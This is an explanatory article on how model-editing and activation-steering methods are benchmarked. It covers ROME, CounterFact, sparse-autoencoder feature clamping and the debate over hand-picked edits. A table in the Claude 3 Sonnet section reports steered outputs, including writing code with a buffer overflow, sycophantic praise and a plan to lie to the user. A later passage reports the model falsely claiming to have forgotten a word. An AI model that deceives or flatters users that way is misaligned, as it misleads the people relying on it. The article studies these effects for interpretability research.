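# Choosing fair tasks and benchmarks for model editing and interpretability interventions

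## What a model edit is and how an edit is tested

Model editing means altering a trained language model so that one chosen fact or behaviour changes and the rest stays the same. Some researchers do it for practical reasons, such as correcting an outdated fact or keeping a chatbot on topic. Others do it to test a theory. If someone claims to know where a model stores a fact, changing the fact at that spot is a good check on the claim. Papers that propose an editing method usually report its success rate alongside those of a few rival methods. These numbers depend on how good the method is, but also on which edits the researchers tried, how they checked them and which rivals they ran.

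### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text, so they vary with the input. A change to a weight lasts until someone reverses it, while a change to an activation, which researchers call an intervention, affects only the run in which it happens.

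Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector after layer $l$ is

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes one token at a time. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless they cancel it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

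Much of the work on interventions also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. For example, $h$ extends further along the baseball direction when the text is about baseball. Some researchers contest the hypothesis, but the steering methods below rely heavily on it.

### Four ways to change what a model does

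Suppose the aim is to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A weight edit rewrites the stored fact. The method that Meng and colleagues propose is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME (the match with the city is a coincidence). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a lookup table, in which a key vector for a subject retrieves a value vector with what the model has stored about that subject. The edit takes three steps:

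1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the MLP's inner activations at the last token of the name. The average is the key, $k_*$.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
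3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that $W$ normally receives. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the tower's key now retrieves the new value. Of all the matrices with that property, $\hat{W}$ has the smallest squared error on the older key–value pairs.

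Steering leaves the weights alone and pushes the activations towards a concept. The simplest way to find a direction for the push is to use labelled examples. Take a set of texts that contain the concept and a set that don't, run the model on both, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

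The difference-in-means direction $w$ is the mean of $H^+$, the activations from texts with the concept, minus the mean of $H^-$, the activations from texts without it. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, which should leave the concept and any other differences between the sets. For example, if the concept is baseball and all the baseball texts are also chattier, the direction will partly represent chattiness. To steer, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ as the model writes, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. It also scales $w$ to length one, so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the change to $h$.

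Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions without any labels. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is, and the decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation:

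$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{enc}\cdot h + b_i^{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and the $b$ terms are constants that the SAE learns. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity so that most features stay at zero for any given token. In the Claude SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 features were active at a time. Training doesn't label the features, so a person, or more often another language model, has to read the texts that activate each one and write a label.

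To edit with a feature, researchers often clamp it, meaning that they fix its activation at a value of their choosing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set the procedure out step by step. First compute the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat{h}$, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Then replace the value of the chosen feature $j$ with a constant $c$ and leave every other feature as it was. Finally decode, and add the error back:

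$$h_{new} = \hat{h} + \left(c - f_j(h)\right)d_j + e = h + \left(c - f_j(h)\right)d_j$$

Adding back $e$ matters because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent in the error. A model that ran on $\hat{h}$ alone would lose that part, and nobody could tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the loss.

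Most of the SAE drops out of the right-hand side, and clamping becomes another push along a direction. The size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. If $c$ is 10, the push is 6 when the feature's activation is 4 and 10 when the feature is inactive. Other researchers instead add a fixed multiple of $d_j$, as with difference-in-means. When Wu and colleagues tried both methods on the same features, addition scored 0.165 on average and clamping 0.088, on a scale from 0 to 2.

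The remaining way, which most users would try first, is to prompt the model for the behaviour or fine-tune it. Prompting puts an instruction before the user's text and does not directly change weights or activations. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes weights but involves no theory about where the fact or behaviour is stored. It can adjust all of the weights or, in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs less compute, only a small set of added ones. Papers on editing mostly use prompting and fine-tuning as baselines that a new method should beat.

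### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

An edited model that completes one sentence with "Rome" may only have tied the word to that exact sentence, or it may now put every landmark in Rome. Editing papers therefore test three properties, illustrated here with one invented prompt for each.

| Property | What it asks | Test prompt | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the edit work on the prompt it was written for? | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Rome |
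| Generalisation | Does it hold when the prompt is reworded? | "To visit the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" | Rome |
| Specificity | Do facts outside the edit stay unchanged? | "The Louvre is in the city of" | Paris |

None of the three success rates means much by itself, because an unedited model passes the specificity test and a model that answers "Rome" to everything passes the other two. Meng and colleagues therefore combine them with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. With rates of 100, 100 and 10 per cent, the ordinary average is 70 per cent and the harmonic mean is 25 per cent.

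Steering towards a topic has no single right answer, so the tests differ from those for facts, but they follow the same idea. Wu and colleagues have a language model grade each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it still responds to the user's instruction and whether it reads fluently. They too take the harmonic mean of the grades. The concept grade corresponds to efficacy, and the other two measure damage, roughly as specificity does for facts.

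### What the evaluator has to decide

Two honest teams can test the same method and report quite different success rates, because the rate depends on six choices that someone must make before measuring it.

1. Which edits to attempt. A team that picks its edits after seeing what its method does well will report a high success rate, even if every single result is true. The difficulty of the edits matters too: Meng and colleagues point to earlier work which found that standard tests often asked for changes the model already considered likely. In steering, Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, filtered for features that looked likely to steer well and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the resulting lists SAEs came out level with LoRA, far above what Wu and colleagues had reported for them. Prompting also did better on the new lists, possibly because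 the labels were simpler, so part of the gain may come from easier targets.

2. Which prompts to test with. Prompts that lie far from the edit miss the damage close to it. On zsRE, an older set of factual questions, the specificity test uses an unrelated fact drawn from a huge pool. The unedited model got 24.2 per cent of these right, and after editing with seven different editors the figure lay between 23.2 and 24.9. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score was a poor detector of damage, since an edit to the Eiffel Tower is much more likely to spill over onto the Louvre than onto, say, the chemistry of salt.

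3. What counts as success. A lenient rule can pass an edit that anyone reading the model's output would call a failure. Suppose that after the edit the model gives Rome 4 per cent, Paris 3 per cent and London 9 per cent. Under the rule that the new answer must beat the old one, the edit succeeds. Under the rule that the new answer must be the model's top choice, it fails. Meng and colleagues use the stricter rule on zsRE and the looser one on CounterFact, the set of edits they built themselves.

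4. Which baselines to run. A method can look strong because the team compared it only with its close relatives and never thought to include a plain prompt. Whether a prompt belongs in the comparison is itself a matter of dispute. Jørgensen and Hansen say it can seem an unfair rival, since developers train these models precisely to follow instructions, although they grant that for most practical purposes the comparison matters. That seems right. Someone who wants control over a model should care that a prompt does the job better, whereas someone asking whether a direction really carries a concept learns little from how well prompts work.

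5. How much tuning each method gets. Researchers know their own method best and tend to spend the most time adjusting it, so its rivals may run below their potential. Two of the rivals to ROME, KE and MEND, are networks that learn to predict weight changes. In their off-the-shelf versions, with training on general text, they reached 65.5 and 75.9 per cent efficacy on zsRE. After training on zsRE's own kind of data they reached 92.4 and 99.4. ROME scored 99.8. Meng and colleagues printed both versions, and a reader who saw only the off-the-shelf ones would have thought ROME's lead on this measure enormous.

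6. How strong to make the steering. Any single setting favours the methods that happen to work best at that setting. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a stronger push made every steering method worse at following the user's instruction, so a setting that brings out the concept for one method may wreck the replies of another. Giving every method an "equal" push doesn't settle the matter, because there are several ways to define equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, used SAE features to switch a Llama model's answer between "is" and "are". Their reference edit switched 175 answers. They then computed the feature values by a different procedure and rescaled the new push to the same length as the reference, and 11 of the 175 switches disappeared. When they rescaled it to change the model's output probabilities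 by the same amount instead, all 175 survived. The second scaling requires looking at the model's outputs on the very input under test, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic.

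## Feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet: edits chosen after the features were found

In May 2024 Anthropic published what is probably the best-known demonstration of steering with SAE features. Eight months earlier its researchers had found readable features in a tiny one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They found features for famous people, cities, bugs in code, flattery and much else, and steered the model with some of them, often with striking effects. They chose each edit to suit a feature they had already found, and the dispute over what the demonstrations prove is mostly about that order.

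### From a prompt to a feature to an edit

The three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, all read the residual stream at the model's middle layer. About 2 per cent of the features in the smallest SAE and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. That left the largest with roughly 12 million live features, still far more than anyone can read, so the team needed ways to search them.

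The team mostly used prompts to find features. They gave the model a phrase such as "The Golden Gate Bridge", looked at which features were most active on the word "Bridge", and read the labels that a language model had written for them. The top five included a feature for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks like Machu Picchu. When the top features only reflected punctuation or phrasing, the team wrote several prompts about the concept and a few without it, and kept the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and on none of the others. They also browsed the neighbours of features they had already found, and ranked features by their estimated effect on a particular next word.

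They steered the model by clamping a feature at every token of the input. The multiples below are relative to the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data.

| Feature | Clamped to | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't |
| Code error | Large positive value | Invented an error message for code without a bug |
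| Code error | Large negative value | Gave the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug |
| Unsafe code | 5× | Wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security hole |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented a stock phrase |
| Secrecy | 5× | Wrote out a plan to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2× | Revealed a word it had claimed to forget, and explained that it cannot forget |

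These are good tests of the labels. The team inferred the meanings of the bridge and transit features from the texts that activate them, then steered on prompts where those features were inactive. Steering with the bridge feature made the model call itself a bridge, which wouldn't happen by accident, so the direction must have something to do with the bridge.

The steering examples are much weaker as an estimate of how often steering works. Templeton and colleagues chose their introductory examples for having straightforward interpretations, and they don't present them as typical. They also adjusted the steering strength for each feature, usually between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation, because the strength that produced interesting behaviour varied. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token forever. They drew random samples of 100 features and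 100 neurons to test whether features are easier to interpret than individual neurons, but they report no steering results for a random sample of features.

### Concepts with no feature

The same team also did the reverse, starting from lists of concepts and checking whether each had a feature. For each concept, they ran a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as Feynman" would fail, but one that mentioned them and "especially Feynman" would just pass.

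Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas of the city. But even in the largest SAE, the researchers could find features for only about 60 per cent of the 32 boroughs, which left about 13 without a known feature.

Whether a concept has a feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest SAE, this threshold is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion live features to have the same chance.

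A missing feature doesn't mean that the SAE has lost the concept altogether. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. A researcher could in principle steer with both at once, but would first have to find the right combination. The demonstrations clamp one labelled feature, which would not isolate New York City in this case.

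### Edits under a streetlight

In *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), published the day the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper called the experiments brilliant but thought the paper fell short of his expectations. He had published ten predictions about it on 5 May, about two weeks earlier. Manifold's prediction-market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list. Casper gave a 95 per cent chance to "streetlight edits", in which researchers pick some features that look interpretable and turn them up or down, and the paper did include these. He gave 5 per cent to edits that nobody had selected by looking at the features first, such as a random subsample of the edits from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes many facts at once. The paper included no edits of this kind.

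In the comments, Zack M. Davis asked whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they were good experiments but didn't show that SAEs could compete with other methods, for two reasons. The first was that the edits were under a streetlight, as in the old joke about a man who looks for his keys there because the light is better. Ideally, Casper said, an experiment would begin with a predetermined edit set, such as the one from Meng and colleagues, and then use SAEs to perform it. The second reason was that there was no baseline.

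An invented example shows how much the order can matter. Someone writes down 100 concepts before looking at the SAE. Forty of them have a feature, and half of those features steer the model well, so 20 of the 100 edits succeed. The same 20 successes support three different success rates:

| Edits counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 concepts on the list | 20 | 20% |
| The 40 concepts with a feature | 20 | 50% |
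| The 20 successes chosen for display | 20 | 100% |

All three are true. The first is the coverage multiplied by the success rate among covered concepts, or 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and it is the one that matters to someone who already has an edit in mind. The last would be 100 per cent for any method that worked at least once. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the borough count gives a rough idea of coverage on one small list. Templeton and colleagues don't say how many features they tried to steer without success, so the success rate can't be calculated from what they report.

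Comparing methods only on the SAE's successes can also reverse the result. Suppose the SAE works on 20 of the 100 concepts and another method works on 30, independently of whether the SAE works. The other method does better on the full list, 30 to 20. On the 20 displayed edits, the SAE scores 20 and the other method scores 6 on average.

The choice of a predetermined list also affects the result, though. Because coverage depends on frequency, an SAE would look good on a list of world capitals and bad on a list of obscure chemical elements. The type of edit matters too. The set Casper names consists of changes to single facts, like moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and clamping a feature for Rome on every input would probably move the Louvre there too. An SAE could fail that test and still be good at changing a model's tone or topic. Casper's demand is reasonable, but the list has to include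 the kind of edit that the method is claimed to make.

### The missing baseline

Casper slightly overstated his other objection. In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues did compare feature steering with a simple alternative. They took one or two positive and negative examples of a concept, usually the ones they had used to find the feature, and computed a difference-in-means direction from them. They then tuned the strength by hand, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the output turned to nonsense. The two methods did about equally well on gender bias and agreement. In the other five cases (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and methamphetamine), only the features steered the model usefully.

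But feature steering had already succeeded in these seven cases, so the rival method could at best match it. Seven cases are also few. If the rival had an independent 50 per cent chance of success in each, it would succeed in two or fewer about 23 per cent of the time. And one or two examples are very few for building a direction; Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept in AxBench. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the comparison as qualitative and say that other methods may do as well or better with more examples. The appendix does suggest that an SAE feature can help when someone has almost no labelled data, which is a real advantage if the result holds up.

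Casper grants that a good comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a lot of computing time before the first edit. If an SAE takes 10,000 hours to train and one hour per edit after that, and another method needs no preparation but takes 11 hours per edit, their total computing times are equal at 1,000 edits. The SAE takes more time in total if there are fewer edits, and less if there are more. A comparison is therefore biased toward the SAE if it ignores training time, and against it if it assigns all of that time to ten edits. The SAE may also be useful for things other than editing, and it isn't obvious how much of the training time should then count toward editing. Casper thinks baselines are still needed, and he seems right, since a comparison can report computing time separately from how well the edits worked.

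Another commenter, Aaron Scher, asked whether clamping the sycophancy features would change the model's score on existing sycophancy benchmarks. Five months later, Anthropic ran a similar test on social bias. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) took 29 features related to bias and political ideology from the same model and ran all of them through standard multiple-choice tests. The researchers still chose the features from the dictionary by topic, so the test didn't measure the dictionary's coverage. But other people had written most of the questions for other purposes, and features that steered badly stayed in the results.

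Turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives" lowered bias scores on nine social dimensions, with little loss of accuracy. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent, but it also raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature doesn't particularly respond to text about age. On questions about immigration, a feature for anti-abortion views shifted the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature specifically about immigration shifted it by only 3.9 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the texts which activate a feature don't reliably predict what steering with it will do. The table of demonstrations above doesn't show this problem, because every feature in it does what its label suggests.

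The study still had few baselines. The researchers did not compare feature steering with other ways of steering activations. In a limited experiment on the abortion and immigration questions, they found that prompting changed the intended answers about as much as feature steering did, and had about as many side effects.

### What a demonstration can establish

Defenders of the original paper can say that Casper wanted an answer to a question Templeton and colleagues hadn't asked. Templeton and colleagues say they steered the model to check whether features have the expected effects, not to improve steering. If the claim is that a production model contains features which people can find, read and use to change its behaviour, a few clear cases are enough, even if they were hand-picked. Similarly, a biologist who reports a new species needs only one good specimen, which doesn't have to come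 from a random sample.

Chris Leong argued in the comments on Casper's post that it was important to learn whether the method works on large models, since people could have given plausible reasons for either outcome. He added that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments but not this one. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so only Anthropic could train an SAE on its activations. On this view, it made sense for Anthropic to do this part and leave the comparisons to others, who can run them on open models. But Leong said he would side more with Casper if Anthropic made no real progress on robustness within a year.

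This is a good defence of running the experiments, and Casper doesn't really dispute it. He counted the safety-related features as a proof of concept for a useful type of task, and he gave the paper credit for that prediction. He objects to claims that go beyond showing what is possible. Templeton and colleagues call feature steering "remarkably effective at modifying model outputs in specific, interpretable ways". Readers will take that to describe how steering usually works, which hand-picked examples can't show. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought the work useful but overrated, and wanted more effort to go into tools that are useful in practice.

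### Discovering concepts and controlling them

The other reply is that a predetermined list of known concepts leaves out what SAEs are best at, which is finding useful concepts that no researcher would have named. An SAE that found a hundred such concepts would get no credit for them. Templeton and colleagues expect the main value of features to come from abstractions that people wouldn't have thought to specify.

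In one experiment, "Scaling Monosemanticity" asked the model to forget a word, and the model falsely claimed to have done so. The paper then examined the features active just before the answer, found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, and turned it up by clamping it. The model then admitted that it still had the word. Few people looking for a more truthful answer would have listed "internal conflict" as the concept to turn up, although a feature for openness and honesty, which almost anyone would have listed, also worked.

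*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general argument. It distinguishes tasks where the concept is an input, such as "Make the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge", from tasks where it is an output, such as "What makes people click on a headline?" A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher can't say in advance that it is the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

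Peng and colleagues then apply this distinction to the evidence. The well-known negative results come from tasks with known concepts, such as steering and detecting whether a text contains a given concept. In one study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues think such results should be expected, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, and because developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so a prompt that asks for a concept usually works.

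The positive results come from tasks with unknown concepts. In a study led by Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, kept the features that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe each one. These descriptions served as hypotheses about what drives the outcome. More of them held up statistically than hypotheses from other methods, including prompting a language model and counting words, and human raters found them more helpful.

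Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in steering. Once a researcher has used the SAE to form the hypothesis that surprise drives clicks, they can test it by labeling the headlines for surprise directly. This test doesn't use the feature, so it will still give the right answer even if the feature missed half of the surprising headlines. In steering, a feature that is wrong half the time gives bad edits.

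This is a convincing defence of research on SAEs, but it mostly answers a different question from Casper's, which was whether SAEs can make specific edits as well as other methods can. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse at this, though they mention newer results that look better and don't rule out further gains. They also acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems, including steering, involve known concepts could accept their whole argument and still see no reason to put more work into SAEs.

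An advantage in discovery also doesn't automatically carry over to control. Once the researchers know that internal conflict matters in the forgetting experiment, they can write a prompt about it, or collect examples and compute a difference-in-means direction. The SAE supplied the idea, but only a comparison on the same edit can show whether its feature is also the best way to act on it.

Researchers can test discovery much as Casper proposed testing editing. They fix the questions in advance, leave the concepts open, and give the same questions to rival methods. The headline study does roughly this, since it fixed the outcome to be predicted from the start and tested other methods on it too. In his review, Casper had already praised similar work, a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues, for using SAEs on tasks that weren't cherry-picked. They had removed an unintended signal, gender, from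 a classifier without any labels that separated it from the intended one. The bias existed before anyone looked at the features, and they used the SAE to help find it.

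## CounterFact: an edit set published with the method it tested

CounterFact is the edit set that Casper wanted people to try with SAEs. Meng and colleagues published it in the same paper as ROME and used it to show that ROME beat its rivals. They built its 21,919 edits from an existing collection of facts rather than from a list of things ROME did well, so the streetlight objection doesn't apply. But the same people designed the method and the test, so the test was unlikely to reveal a problem they hadn't thought of when designing the method, which is roughly what happened with specificity.

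### Writing a fact at the end of a name

To use ROME, a researcher has to decide where in the model to write. Meng and colleagues looked for the place with a procedure they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the model normally and save every activation. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
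3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries much of what the model needs to recall the fact.

The noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, from layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs from ten neighbouring layers at the same token recovered 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

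Each token can draw only on itself and the text before it, so the model first has a subject's full name at the name's last token. Meng and colleagues infer that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at that token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. Based on this account, ROME changes one matrix in GPT-2 XL, in layer 18 of 48. The key for the Eiffel Tower comes from the token "Tower" and doesn't depend on the words "is in the city of", which follow it.

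### False facts and their neighbours

Meng and colleagues wanted a new set partly because Peter Hase and colleagues had found in 2021 that the target answers in standard sets were often ones the model already rated as likely. In zsRE, each edit's target is a true fact, for example that the Panzer 58, a tank, dates from 1958. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the target answer to 22.2 per cent of these questions. When a model already favours an answer, a small change is enough to produce it, so a weak editing method can pass the test.

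The edits in CounterFact therefore ask for something false. Meng and colleagues started from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation, and built each record in five steps:

1. Take a true fact, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara.
2. Draw a false answer from the other answers that ParaRel lists for the same relation. Here it was Glasgow.
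3. Use one template for the edit and two others as paraphrase prompts.
4. Search Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects that share the true answer, and sample ten neighbourhood prompts about them.
5. Add generation prompts, which lead the model to write about the subject without asking for the fact directly.

| Part of the record | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow |
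| Paraphrase prompt | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow |
| Neighbourhood prompt | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara |
| Generation prompt | "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" | Text that fits Glasgow |

The neighbours are a better test than zsRE's unrelated questions. Meng and colleagues expected nearby subjects to have similar activations, so a careless edit to a fact about Gazi University would probably affect the model's answers about the Turkish Historical Society too.

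The false answers start with a low probability, but the true ones often do too. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, the true answer was on average only 4.8 percentage points more probable than the false one, and the false answer was already more probable in 22.2 per cent of the records (coincidentally the same figure as on zsRE, which has a stricter rule for a correct answer). In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, on about a tenth of the set, and it produced the true answer within 36 tokens for only 32.6 per cent of the prompts. Many CounterFact edits therefore replace a fact the model wouldn't have stated anyway, which is probably easier than replacing one it would have stated.

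### The success rule and the combined score

Write $o^*$ for the new, false answer and $o^c$ for the correct one. An edit succeeds on the edit prompt if, afterwards,

$$P(o^*) > P(o^c)$$

The same rule applies to the paraphrase prompts. For the neighbourhood prompts it runs the other way, and the correct answer has to stay ahead. The three success rates are the Efficacy Score (ES), the Paraphrase Score (PS) and the Neighborhood Score (NS), and the combined score is their harmonic mean:

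$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{ES} + \dfrac{1}{PS} + \dfrac{1}{NS}}$$

For ROME on GPT-2 XL the three rates are 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4 per cent, which gives 89.2.

Because a model can pass this rule while preferring a third answer, Meng and colleagues also report the average margin between the new answer and the correct one. On the edit prompts, ROME put the new answer 97.9 percentage points ahead, so the rule barely overstated its success there. On the paraphrase prompts, ROME's margin was 62.7 points. MEND passed 65.4 per cent of the paraphrase prompts, but its margin was 12.2 points. The rule is loosest for the neighbours. If an edit whose new answer is Glasgow makes the model place the Turkish Historical Society in Edinburgh instead of Ankara, the prompt still passes as long as Ankara stays more probable than Glasgow.

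Some papers, including *HiEdit* (2026), still use the rule, while others use stricter versions. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the model's top choice, and *ALOE* (2026), which presents another editing method, requires an exact match. Two recent papers can therefore both report "efficacy on CounterFact" but measure it differently, even without counting later tests that use free generation and negated questions.

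### Where the gap between methods opens

ROME was one of several methods that did well on zsRE. Across 10,000 records, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 per cent efficacy, about the same as ROME. ROME also handled reworded questions well, though not as well as the versions of KE and MEND trained on zsRE.

ROME outperformed the other methods on CounterFact by a wide margin. The results below are percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far any single weight may move. Knowledge Neurons picks out a few neurons linked to a fact and rewrites the weights attached to them.

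| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
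| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Efficacy hardly separates the methods, since six of the eight score above 99. They differ more in whether they can generalise and stay specific at the same time. Fine-tuning applied the edit to most reworded prompts, but it also ranked the new answer above the correct one for most neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning preserved the neighbours' answers but failed on half of the reworded prompts. Only ROME did well on both. The contrast was greater on GPT-J, where fine-tuning kept 10.3 per cent of the neighbours right and ROME kept 78.9 per cent.

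Meng and colleagues took some care over the baselines. They tried fine-tuning at different layers and, for the constrained version, with different limits, on 50 random CounterFact records. They also retrained KE and MEND on CounterFact's own data. Retraining on the benchmark's data had helped both methods on zsRE, but on CounterFact it made them answer almost every neighbour wrongly. They kept the default training settings, so the developers of KE and MEND might have found better ones, but a specificity of 5.5 per cent is far below ROME's 75.4. They didn't include a plain prompt stating the new fact as a baseline.

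Fifteen volunteers also compared texts by edited models for 50 of the false facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to pick ROME's text than the text from constrained fine-tuning as more consistent with the new fact. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a loss that did not show up in the automatic fluency score, which is based on repetition.

These scores are now out of date. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran AlphaEdit, a method from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*. After 2,000 consecutive edits to Llama3-8B, it reached 99.25 per cent efficacy, 93.40 generalisation and 68.96 specificity under the same success rule.

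### Why the neighbours were easy for ROME

ROME's specificity of 75.4 per cent is only 2.7 points below that of the unedited model. The formula for the edit explains most of this. Let $k$ be the key at any token in any prompt. After the edit, the matrix returns

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + r(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad r(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The bracket is the edit's full change for the Eiffel Tower, and $r(k)$ is the fraction of that change applied to a key $k$. This fraction is about 1 at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and 0 for a key that is orthogonal to the tower's key after the adjustment by $C$.

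Now take the neighbourhood prompt "The Louvre is in the city of":

1. The edited layer computes a key for each token of the prompt. None of these tokens belongs to the name "Eiffel Tower".
2. The share $r(k)$ is therefore small at every token, unless the model represents the Louvre and the tower very similarly.
3. With small shares everywhere, the layer's outputs barely change, and neither does anything the later layers compute from them.
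4. The model answers "Paris", as it did before the edit.

Fine-tuning has no such protection. It adjusts the weights using every token in the edit prompt, including "is in the city of". Neighbourhood prompts often contain the same words, so fine-tuning tends to change the model's answers to them too, while ROME mostly doesn't.

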